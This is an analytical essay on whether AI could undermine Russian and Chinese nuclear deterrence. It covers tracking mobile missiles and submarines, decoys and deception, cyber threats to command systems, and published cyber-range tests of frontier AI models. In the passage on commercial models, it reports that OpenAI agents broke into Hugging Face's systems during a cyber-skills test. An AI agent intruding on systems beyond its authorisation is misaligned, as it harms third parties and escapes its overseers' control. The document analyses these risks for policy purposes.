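The best-known wartime search for mobile missiles went badly. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from launchers hidden in the desert. The US Air Force's official study, the Gulf War Air Power Survey, counted nearly 1,500 strikes against targets connected with the Scuds but found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Aircrews saw missiles launched on 42 occasions and located the launcher well enough to attack it on only eight. These aircrews controlled the sky over open desert, an advantage American aircraft could not count on over Siberia or inland China. The Scud hunt shows how hard it is to find mobile launchers, but it relied on sensors and computers 35 years older than today's, so it is weaker evidence of what the United States can do now.

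The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green (2015) draw a different lesson from the Cold War in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. They argue that the United States developed substantial means of tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that most analysts have underrated how well these worked. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, summarises the programmes they documented, which included underwater listening networks, the interception of signals from aircraft and satellites, and later drones that tracked mobile missiles. He praises the research but expects critics to object that it often describes the programmes' achievements with words such as "likely" and "could have". This wording matters because records can show that the Navy followed many Soviet submarines without showing that it could have followed all of them on the day of a war.

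Long and Green's history also weakens the common argument that mobile forces are safe because nobody has publicly demonstrated the ability to track them. The United States kept its Cold War successes secret and would presumably do the same with new ones, so Moscow and Beijing can infer very little from the lack of a public demonstration.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label objects in drone video, offers more recent evidence of what recognition software can do. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir. The system puts reports from many sensors on one map and helps staff choose targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. Recognition software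 has probably improved since, but the result shows that a change in background can make a program much less accurate, and Russian launchers spend much of the year in snow.

American forces also used AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. The number of targets they struck would be a poor measure of how well AI can find nuclear launchers, since many targets in any air campaign are buildings whose locations are already known. A useful comparison would count mobile launchers separately, including those the software missed, as well as the decoys it mistook for launchers. Even if the software did well in Iran, it would probably do less well in Russia or China, which are much larger and have stronger air defences.

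### How navies search for submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly with sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener's position, but it shows only the direction of a sound, so the listener has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. But the pulse reveals the transmitter, and submarines have coatings that absorb some of the sound.

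Passive sonar has become less effective as submarines have become quieter. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that its detection range appears to be shrinking for all submarines, despite better sensors and software, and that nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither has heard the other. Navies have therefore come to rely more on active sonar.

Machine learning could help find submarines by separating their sound from that of ships, whales and waves, and by combining many weak detections into one track. Winter-Levy adds that instruments that sense the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull could also help, as could satellite radar, which might pick up faint wakes. But software can recover only what reaches the sensor. In the simplest model, sound spreads evenly in all directions and its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so extending the range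 tenfold means detecting a sound a hundred times weaker. Stefanick argues that software in general cannot make up for quieter submarines and a noisier sea, because a detector set to pick up weaker signals also produces more false alarms.

Uncrewed vehicles offer another way to improve the search, by multiplying the sensors. A standard formula gives the chance that vehicles searching at random will detect a submarine:

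1 − exp(−WvNt ÷ A)

Here N is the number of vehicles, v their speed, t the time they search, and A the area they search. W is the sweep width, roughly the width of the strip that each vehicle searches. If 1,000 vehicles with a sweep width of 10 kilometres search a million square kilometres at 10 km/h for 10 hours, they have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a given submarine. If the sweep width is only one kilometre, the chance falls below 10 per cent, and the vehicles would need 100 hours to reach 63 per cent.

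The example overstates the vehicles' performance, because many small ones could not sustain 10 km/h for long. Underwater gliders, which use little energy and can stay at sea for months, travel at about 1 km/h. At that speed and a sweep width of one kilometre, the chance of detection after 10 hours is about one per cent. Faster vehicles drain their batteries sooner and make more noise, which masks the sounds they are listening for.

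A detection must also reach someone who can act on it. Radio barely works underwater, so an underwater vehicle has to surface or send a sound signal that the submarine might hear. After an hour at 10 km/h, the submarine could be anywhere within an area of about 310 square kilometres. That area is much smaller than for a launcher on the road, so the hunters have more time, but they still have to bring an aircraft, a ship or another submarine there.

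Instead of searching at random, the hunters can also wait outside a port, where satellites can see a submarine leave on the surface, and follow it from there. If they could confine the search to 10,000 square kilometres, only 100 vehicles with a sweep width of one kilometre would have a 63 per cent chance of finding the submarine in the same 10 hours. American attack submarines, which carry torpedoes and hunt other vessels, can follow a submarine from port without AI. Success depends more on who controls the waters near the port than on software.

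### Chinese and Russian protected waters

American missile submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean and need little protection. Chinese and Russian submarines are easier for American attack submarines to detect, and their bases are close to American allies that can watch them leave. Both countries therefore keep them mainly in defended waters near home, which naval analysts call bastions. Stefanick places Russia's bastions in the Barents and Kara Seas, the Sea of Okhotsk and nearby waters off Kamchatka, and China's in the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea, and perhaps parts of the East China Sea and the shallow Bohai Gulf.

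The Barents Sea covers about 1.4 million square kilometres, the Sea of Okhotsk about 1.6 million and the South China Sea about 3.5 million, so the searching vehicles in the example would have more area to search in any of them. They would also have to work among Russian or Chinese warships, attack submarines, aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. The Yellow Sea is much smaller, at about 0.4 million square kilometres, but an American force there would be within easy reach of Chinese forces on the coast.

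China's submarine force is more vulnerable than Russia's to a partly successful search, because China has fewer than half as many missile submarines. Losing two at sea might eliminate most of the missiles it had there. But China depends less on submarines than Russia does, since it has more silos and has rarely kept much of its arsenal at sea.

The United States was good at finding Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were louder than American ones, and to reach the open Atlantic they had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Submarines that stay in a bastion no longer have to pass through these gaps. The US Navy also has fewer attack submarines to search with. Stefanick counts 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. In a war, they would also have to attack ships, strike targets on land and gather intelligence.

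Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, and thinks they will remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. His main reason is geography. China can lay seabed sensors off its own coast, connect them by cable, repair them and defend them. The United States would have to install a network in the same waters secretly, and China could cut it. China would therefore have better data for the same recognition software. His argument is strongest for submarines that are already in a bastion in wartime, and weaker for a Chinese submarine that leaves port in peacetime, when American vessels may legally be in much of the South China Sea.

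He also reports hints of American interest in hunting these submarines. Public US strategy no longer calls for attacking them, though it did in 1986. But the naval analyst Bradford Dismukes wrote in 2020 that the Navy had indicated it was considering how to "deny the bastions", and the head of US Pacific Command told Congress in 2018 that an armed Chinese missile submarine had to be "countered". Neither statement shows that the Navy could hunt these submarines successfully.

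### Ways to hide from AI

Many ways to defeat a search are cheap. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy, drew on a paper by Thomas MacDonald, an analyst now at Lawrence Livermore, to suggest stretching netting over roads and building decoys that look and act like launchers. In a crisis, Russia or China could also attack the satellites and move launchers through the resulting gaps in coverage, though Washington might read that as the start of a war.

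Decoys could greatly increase the number of false alarms. In the false-alarm example, the better detector mistakes only 0.01 per cent of ordinary vehicles for launchers. If the defender added 900 decoys that triggered it as often as real launchers do, it would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which 99 would be real launchers. An attacker using two warheads for each alarm would need about 2,180, far more than the United States has on deployed missiles. To work this well, the decoys would have to copy everything the sensors could measure, including heat, weight on soft ground, escorts and radio traffic. An inflatable model might fool a camera but not an infrared sensor.

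An attacker tracking a launcher loses sight of it when it enters a tunnel, and cannot tell from above whether it has stopped inside. If the tunnel has several exits, the attacker has to watch or attack every one. But tunnel entrances do not move, so an attacker can list them in peacetime and try to block them. Tunnels therefore protect launchers best when there are more entrances than the attacker has warheads to spare.

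Radio silence, which militaries call emission control, deprives an attacker of intercepted signals that would help narrow a search. Launcher crews can receive orders without transmitting, but their commanders then don't know whether a launcher has broken down or been destroyed. Submarine crews accept the same tradeoff. They can also release devices that play recorded submarine noise, or place them in advance, to cause false detections by listening networks.

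The defender can also attack the recognition software by corrupting what it learns. RAND's commentary *Military Deception* (2019) suggests adding the tell-tale flaws of computer-made fakes to genuine radio traffic, so that software trained to reject fakes would also reject real signals. To correct this, the attacker would need examples it knew were genuine, and the defender would reveal as few of those as possible. Pictures of a launcher in a parade, for example, don't show what it looks like under a net in a forest with its engine off.

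Measures that protect a mobile launcher from one threat can expose it to another. A launcher that drives fast forces the attacker to spread warheads over a larger area, but moving-target radar detects it more easily. Staying still under cover avoids that radar, but a single warhead can then destroy the launcher if an agent or an intercepted message reveals its location. Li suggested that China occasionally move its launchers in peacetime, under cloud cover and without warheads, to show that it could evade tracking. Neither government can check whether such measures work. China doesn't know whether its decoys deceive American software, and the United States cannot be sure that its software would recognise unfamiliar decoys.

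### Whether AI favours finding or hiding

Several writers think mobile launchers and submarines are becoming easier to find. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) argues that advanced technology is making the United States and others increasingly able to attack even mobile nuclear forces. *The Standstill Conundrum* goes further and warns that new sensors and data analysis may leave states unable to guarantee retaliation. These writers are right at least about sensing, since there are more satellites, they pass overhead more often, and computers can now examine every image.

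Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, argues the opposite in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He says that deception can make even a very intelligent opponent act stupidly, and that it takes few resources. He imagines AI systems that work as "fog-of-war machines", planning deceptions that fill an enemy's sensors with plausible but false data. On this view, AI helps the side trying to deceive, which in a nuclear standoff would usually be the country protecting its launchers.

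*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a larger RAND study, treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions. Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary but advise the US military to use AI in ways that exploit deception and large numbers of weapons. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, the study examines what happens when human brainpower is no longer a bottleneck. The search for launchers would then be limited by the quality of the data, which the defender can influence, rather than by the number of analysts. The study is not independent support for Geist, because he is one of its seven authors and co-wrote the 2019 commentary on deception.

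An Australian defence paper, *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, is consistent with both sides of the dispute, describing AI as excellent at finding things in a cluttered background but easy to fool. AI's performance therefore depends heavily on whether the defender is trying to fool it. The software might do very well against a garrison that follows the same routine every month, but it could fail within days if the garrison changed its vehicles, routes and radio habits.

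The sides also disagree about whether defenders would have time to adapt. Geist, like Stefanick, assumes that a defender can adapt as the searcher improves. pimpale expects a country with a large lead in AI to design and build new sensors faster than its rival can respond, and estimates that the leading country could gain a decisive advantage within two to five years. Russia would be especially vulnerable on this view because it has no significant AI industry. But pimpale accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit how fast AI could speed up development, and that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. Netting and dummy lorries don't require advanced AI. A sudden, secret lead should worry Beijing and Moscow most, because a defender that doesn't know its launchers are visible has no reason to change how it hides them.

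A sudden lead in AI would matter only if it eased one of the limits on the search, by bringing the false-positive rate near 0.01 per cent against good decoys, cutting the delay between the last sighting and the strike to minutes, or extending the sweep width against a quiet submarine to many kilometres. Software alone might achieve the first two for launchers in open country, if enough satellites were overhead. Sweep width depends mostly on physics and on sensors that would have to survive in Russian or Chinese waters. Mobile launchers are therefore likely to become vulnerable before submarines do, and Chinese launchers that still rely on old routines would be the first at risk. Nothing public shows that the United States can track either force as a whole, and destroying every weapon in it would require much more than tracking most of them.

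## Whether AI endangers command, warning and communications

An attacker that could not find every launcher and submarine might still prevent retaliation by keeping orders to fire from reaching the crews. In the earlier illustration, blocked orders prevented the launch of a quarter of the surviving warheads, but a complete failure of communications would prevent the launch of all of them.

### From detection to launch

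An American missile launched from the Great Plains would take about 30 minutes to reach Russia or China. Infrared satellites could see its exhaust within a minute or two, but ground radars could confirm the attack only once the missile rose above their horizon, perhaps 15 minutes after launch. Officers would have to decide whether the reports were genuine and reach the leaders who can authorise retaliation. The leaders' order would need codes to prove to the crews that it was authentic, and the crews would need a few minutes to act on it.

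If detection and confirmation took 15 minutes and sending and carrying out the order took another five, the leaders would have about ten minutes to decide. They might have almost no time if a submarine-launched missile arrived in 14 minutes, the flight time Li assumed.

A government that wants to launch on warning has to finish all of this before the first warheads land, so an intruder who delayed it by ten minutes could defeat the plan. The same delay would matter much less to a government that planned to absorb the attack and retaliate hours later, though it would have to rely on whatever commanders, cables and transmitters survived. China's system also has to carry orders to release warheads from storage, so a failure during a crisis could leave many missiles unarmed.

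### Which parts an intruder could reach

The links that carry launch orders tend to be the oldest and most isolated part of a command system. Until 2019 the US Air Force passed orders to its missile crews through computers that used eight-inch floppy disks. Nobody can reach such equipment over the internet, but it is still not safe, because technicians bring in spare parts and test equipment. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which had no internet connection.

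Warning systems, staff communications and the networks that manage depots and transport are usually newer and have more outside connections. China's warning system is especially new. *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (China Brief, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation) cites a Pentagon assessment that Beijing is building early-warning sensors in space and on the ground. The danger from an intrusion depends largely on how Russia and China connect these newer parts to the older ones, and very little about those connections is public.

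Some parts of nuclear command, warning and communications systems also serve conventional forces. Analysts call it entanglement when nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors or communications, so that an attack on one hits the other. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI give the example of Russia's Iskander launcher, which fires short-range missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. American early-warning satellites are entangled too, because they detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. In China, some DF-26 launchers have a nuclear mission, and the rest threaten American bases and ships with conventional warheads.

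If nuclear and conventional DF-26 units share a communications network, American hackers who broke into it to protect an aircraft carrier would also be inside a nuclear network. They might not know this, and Beijing could not be sure that they only meant to protect the carrier. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe a similar case in space, in which a state uses AI to attack a system that supports both nuclear and conventional weapons, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

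### What AI could add

Most large programs contain unnoticed mistakes, some of which would let an intruder in. AI can search for these flaws much faster than human experts, and in many programs at once. In remarks that appeared in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, but has not created new ways to attack.

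Old military equipment probably has many software weaknesses, but an AI needs a copy of the software or a connection to it to find them. Anyone can buy the commercial products that run an office network, but the code in a Russian launch-control computer is secret. AI should therefore help an intruder more with the modern, connected parts of a command system than with the launch links.

AI also makes forgery easier. According to China Brief, Chinese authors worry that fake recordings of civilian or military leaders could reach another country's intelligence services and mislead them about the leaders' intentions. A fake video might affect how leaders interpret an ambiguous warning when they have ten minutes to decide. It could not make crews launch a missile, because they act on codes rather than a leader's face or voice.

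An intruder who corrupted the warning data could hide a real attack or invent a false one, and protecting against one makes the other easier. Suppose an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of gaining control of the satellite data and, independently, the same chance with the radar data. If officers believe an attack is real only when both sources report it, the intruder has a 1 per cent chance of being able to invent an attack and a 19 per cent chance of being able to hide one. If officers accept either report alone, these chances are reversed.

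In November 1979 a training scenario in an American warning computer made it appear that the Soviet Union had launched a massive attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected nothing. A similar check would be harder if officers saw only a summary that AI had produced from all the sensors. Chinese authors fear that an adversary could feed such software misleading data. The software would also be hard to train and test, since nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack.

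### AI cyber capability in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one range, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. The results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control equipment, and Zero Energy, a better-protected company network that AISI used in tests it reported in December.

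| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for the two Astra models, which are also from OpenAI. The counts exclude one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers had not planted any route into the network, so the models had to find their own.

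On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. The designation rests on the company's own judgement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none in the hardest class, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

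None of the published tests involved an isolated military network. In The Last Ones, the model started with network access, which is the hardest thing to get when a network has no outside connection. In Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the range had automated protection but no human defenders, and that AISI had turned off some standard security features. The models also faced Windows systems, which are written about extensively in public, whereas there is no comparable public material on Chinese launch equipment.

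In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A neglected office network at a missile base could well be easier to enter than Zero Energy, though the base's launch links could be far harder.

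### How these models look from Beijing and Moscow

Foreign governments have reasons to treat OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as American state capabilities, even though both companies are private. AISI, a British agency, tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A Chinese analyst could reasonably assume that American intelligence agencies can obtain such a version too. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber functions to selected testers, which keeps criminals from using them but does nothing to reassure the Chinese government about how the US government might use them.

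American contractors add to this impression. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, ranks commercial AI models in a "Cyber Weapon Index" and urges the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch". Booz Allen has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells cyber services to the US government, and no public evidence shows that any American agency has used these models against Russian or Chinese nuclear networks. But foreign analysts who read such language have little reason to separate the companies from the state.

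A commercial model might cause an intrusion that no government ordered. In July 2026, during a test of their cyber skills, OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If similar agents got into a Chinese military network, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe an American company's explanation.

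The purpose of an intrusion can be unclear even when a government has ordered it. A spy who wants to read messages and a saboteur who wants to block them later both have to get in, stay hidden and learn how the network works, so the victim may not be able to tell them apart until the saboteur acts. In remarks prepared for a speech in November, Horne accused Russia of sustained attempts to penetrate British military networks, but the attempts alone do not show whether Moscow wants information or the ability to disrupt those networks.

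A hacker's choice of target sometimes reveals whether the aim is spying or sabotage. In February 2024 American agencies concluded that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage, partly because the civilian infrastructure it had entered offered little worth spying on. Nuclear command networks are among the most valuable targets for both spies and saboteurs, so the choice of target does not reveal the aim there. AI makes this problem worse if it shortens the time an intruder needs to turn access into damage, because the victim then has less time to investigate.

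### The North Korean precedent

China Brief reports that Chinese experts cite American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear weapons programme under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama as an example of what China may face. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean missile tests. In 2016 the Musudan, a new North Korean missile, failed in seven of its eight tests.

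The United States may have had little to do with these failures. New missiles often fail, and other North Korean missiles flew successfully in the same year. In 2017 North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles with a different engine, which suggests that the Musudan's design may have been at fault. No public evidence ties a particular failure to an American attack. Reuters reported in 2015 that an earlier American attempt to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme had failed because the Americans could not reach the isolated computers that ran the programme.

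Even if the sabotage worked, disrupting a few tests would be much easier than stopping hundreds of deployed missiles on the same day. The precedent is therefore better evidence of American intentions than of American capability. If the reports are accurate, Washington was willing to attack a nuclear-armed country's missile programme in peacetime, and Chinese planners can draw that conclusion whether or not the attacks worked.

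### Repairs and back-up channels

The owner of a network can use the same AI to find flaws and repair them. OpenAI, for example, said it was reporting two flaws that Astra had found to the people who maintain the software. The owner also has advantages over an intruder, because it has the code, doesn't need to hide, and can test the system for as long as it likes. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists the survivability and resilience of nuclear forces among the areas where AI could reduce nuclear risk.

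Repairs are slower in a nuclear command system than in an ordinary company. Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours, but a hasty repair to a launch network could stop an order from getting through. Engineers therefore have to test each change thoroughly, and some old equipment may be impossible to update. An intruder who found a flaw could use it until it was repaired.

Back-up channels limit the damage from unrepaired flaws. If an intruder has an 80 per cent chance of blocking any one channel, the chance of blocking all of them is about 51 per cent with three independent channels and about 26 per cent with six. If all six use the same faulty software, the chance could remain at 80 per cent, so an old radio link that shares nothing with the main network may add more protection than another modern one. Analysts link Russia's back-up transmitters at Yurya to Perimeter, a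 system for ordering retaliation if the leaders are dead. Chinese analysts have recommended more redundancy and networks whose structure is harder for an enemy to map.

### Mistaking access for control

An assessor who reads about a successful intrusion can mistake access to one network for control over launch. Suppose American hackers, helped by AI, were reading the email of a Chinese missile brigade. They might learn when its launchers would leave garrison, which would help satellites find them. But to prevent a launch, they would have to block every channel that could carry the order, and keep them all blocked for as long as the crews could still fire. To cause a launch, they would also have to forge the codes.

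A report that AI has penetrated a nuclear network does not by itself justify changing the estimate of how many launch orders would get through. An assessor also needs to know which network the intruders entered, whether they could change anything there or only read it, and what other routes an order could take.

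## Whether all these means together could disarm Russia or China

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to succeed against almost every weapon at once. Suppose 100 mobile launchers have left their garrisons, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one and a 90 per cent chance of hitting any it finds. The chance of destroying a given launcher is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so 19 launchers survive on average. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.81¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion.

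To have an even chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker would need a 99.3 per cent chance of destroying each one. Even if the chances of finding and of hitting a launcher each rose to 99 per cent, two would survive on average, and the attacker would destroy all 100 only about 13 per cent of the time.

### The whole force

The table applies the same two levels of performance to each country's whole force during a crisis. It assumes that all mobile launchers are out of garrison and that three Chinese and six Russian missile submarines are at sea. The attack destroys every submarine in port and every bomber, and each silo has a 4 per cent chance of surviving the two warheads aimed at it. China has missiles in 100 silos and Russia in all 126 of its silos. Orders reach three-quarters of the surviving missiles, and the 44 American interceptors perform as they did in the earlier example.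 Each Chinese missile carries one warhead and each Russian missile three, which is close to the present Russian average.

| Chance of finding, and of then hitting, each launcher or submarine | China, 90% | China, 99% | Russia, 90% | Russia, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles surviving in silos | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Missiles surviving on launchers | 25 | 3 | 38 | 4 |
| Missiles surviving on submarines | 7 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
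| Warheads launched | 27 | 6 | 137 | 25 |
| Warheads arriving | 17 | fewer than 1 | 127 | 15 |

At 90 per cent, both countries could still devastate the United States. At 99 per cent, the chance that no warhead arrives is about 70 per cent for China and about 5 per cent for Russia. No public evidence suggests that the United States is near 99 per cent against launchers or submarines, but the table shows that several partial successes could together disarm China even if none would alone.

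China could reverse that result without hiding its forces better. If it launched 20 of its silo missiles before the attack reached them, about 15 warheads would arrive. If all 343 silos held missiles and China launched none early, about three warheads would arrive.

The United States could also run short of warheads. If it aimed two at every silo, it would have about five left for each mobile launcher in either country. Li's method requires eight per launcher to hit 99 per cent of launchers moving at 40 km/h, so the United States would need very recent sightings or slower targets to reach that level.

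### When weapons survive or fail together

Whether one weapon survives is probably correlated with whether the others do. Suppose all 100 launchers rely on the same camouflage, and the attacker has an 81 per cent chance of seeing through it. The attacker would then destroy either all the launchers or none. On average 19 would still survive, but the chance that none survives would rise from less than one in a billion to 81 per cent.

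Real forces lie between these extremes, but even a small chance of a shared weakness can account for most of the risk. If there were one chance in a hundred that a spy had revealed every launcher's position, and the attacker could hit whatever it found, the chance of destroying them all would be about one in a hundred. An assessor would then learn almost nothing about the risk from the calculation for independent launchers.

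A single failure that affects every strike can also save the force. An attacker with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would destroy all 100 about 90 per cent of the time. If there were also a 5 per cent chance that a new decoy or a faulty software update blinded all the attacker's sensors, its chance of complete success would fall to about 86 per cent. If the sensors were blinded, nearly the whole force would survive, whereas separate failures would usually spare only one or two launchers.

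Silos, launchers and submarines have few weaknesses in common, which is a good reason to keep all three. But all of them depend on the command system, and China's missiles also depend in peacetime on a small number of warhead depots. Attacking these shared dependencies is a more plausible way to disarm either country than finding several hundred weapons one at a time.

### Three views of a large AI lead

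Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. In a 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs and a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, they argue that an attacker must be nearly certain of success against every part of a force at the same moment, while the defender needs only to create doubt, often with simple equipment.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He argues that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive, and that a country with a large AI lead could bring the cost down by the mid-2030s. That country would have to prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, launchers and silos, intercept the surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale also wrote the longer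 blog post on counterforce, under the name pimpale.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would break nuclear deterrence, but they do not rule it out. AGI here means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that the first country to develop it will not "rule the world" if deterrence holds, and that everyone will be in danger if deterrence breaks, whichever country develops AGI first.

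Deterrence could also weaken without failing completely. An American lead that reduced Chinese retaliation from 100 warheads to ten would leave China able to retaliate, but supporters of damage limitation would consider it a great gain. Winter-Levy describes the disagreement as political: many academics think that even 10 per cent of a rival's arsenal would be devastating, whereas US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A lead might also help the United States without affecting nuclear forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this "subnuclear dominance" and distinguishes it from a monopoly on power that would overturn the nuclear balance.

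### Sensing

Pimpale expects large constellations of radar satellites to find launchers and submarine wakes. Other satellites would use lasers to detect submarines down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones would then follow the submarines. He concedes in the longer post that no method is decisive alone. Clouds and sea ice block the lasers, and ice also hides wakes from radar. An attacker could wait for clear weather over one patrol area, but would need to locate every submarine on the same day.

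Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that the defender can add decoys and noise. Goldstein and Salib argue that even AGI could not recover the sound of a submarine's engine once the sea had obscured it. Launchers on land lack this natural protection, so the sceptics' case about them depends more on Russia and China hiding them well.

### Industrial production

Pimpale illustrates his cost argument with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. At those prices, building defences is a losing competition. He thinks military hardware might cost a tenth as much to develop and make if AI did most of the engineering and administration. If interceptors became cheaper still, at $100,000 each, the defence would have the advantage.

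Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI eliminated both, between a third and a half of the cost would remain. To bring the total down to a tenth, AI would also have to cut production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths, and those include welding, assembly and materials. He expects components to become cheaper too, because much of their price covers design and testing. But mass production already spreads design costs over many units, so AI would save less per unit on 100,000 interceptors than on a dozen.

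Pimpale's own figures for interceptors in orbit also favour the country with the missiles. The longer post estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion, including launch, and assumes that each missile in a salvo from one place would require another 10,000. Each extra missile would therefore cost the defence about $2 billion. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean missile would take fewer interceptors, though still more than 1,600, which would cost at least $320 million at Pimpale's price.

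A successful first strike would narrow this gap. If it destroyed 98 per cent of the rival's missiles, the rival would have to buy 50 more for one extra missile to survive. Cheap interceptors would therefore help most if the United States could already find nearly all of the rival's missiles.

Winter-Levy doubts that interceptors would be enough even then, because a country could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and a government could smuggle a weapon into the United States before a war. The longer post gives Poseidon little weight because Russia has not shown that it works and an attack could destroy the submarines that carry it. Smuggling would be harder to rule out, though weapons hidden abroad could be found or stolen.

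### Simultaneity

Pimpale suggests that the United States could destroy everything at once with a surprise attack in peacetime, when most launchers are in garrison. American submarines near the coast could fire missiles on low paths, covering 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. The longer post estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order retaliation, and suggests using cyberattacks to delay them further.

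Lieber and Press relied on the same kind of surprise in their 2006 model. AI might help plan the attack, but the United States would still have to prepare submarines, aircraft and crews for months without a leak. The longer post calls this coordination the biggest uncertainty in defeating launch on warning.

The rest of Pimpale's plan would also make surprise harder to achieve, because a government that watched the United States put 100,000 interceptors into orbit would have a strong reason to move its launchers out of garrison. Pimpale accepts that a country worried about its submarines might keep launchers on patrol all the time.

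His estimate of casualties depends on surprise too. He thinks very accurate, low-yield weapons could keep deaths to tens of thousands, which might make an attack politically acceptable. Such weapons could destroy fixed silos and garrisons. But if the launchers had already dispersed, the attacker might have to cover long stretches of road with much larger warheads, as in Li's calculation.

### The rival's time to adapt

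Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether the United States turns progress in AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, those rivals could be vulnerable for a time. He thinks governments would need time to test new systems and rewrite their plans even if the technology arrived overnight.

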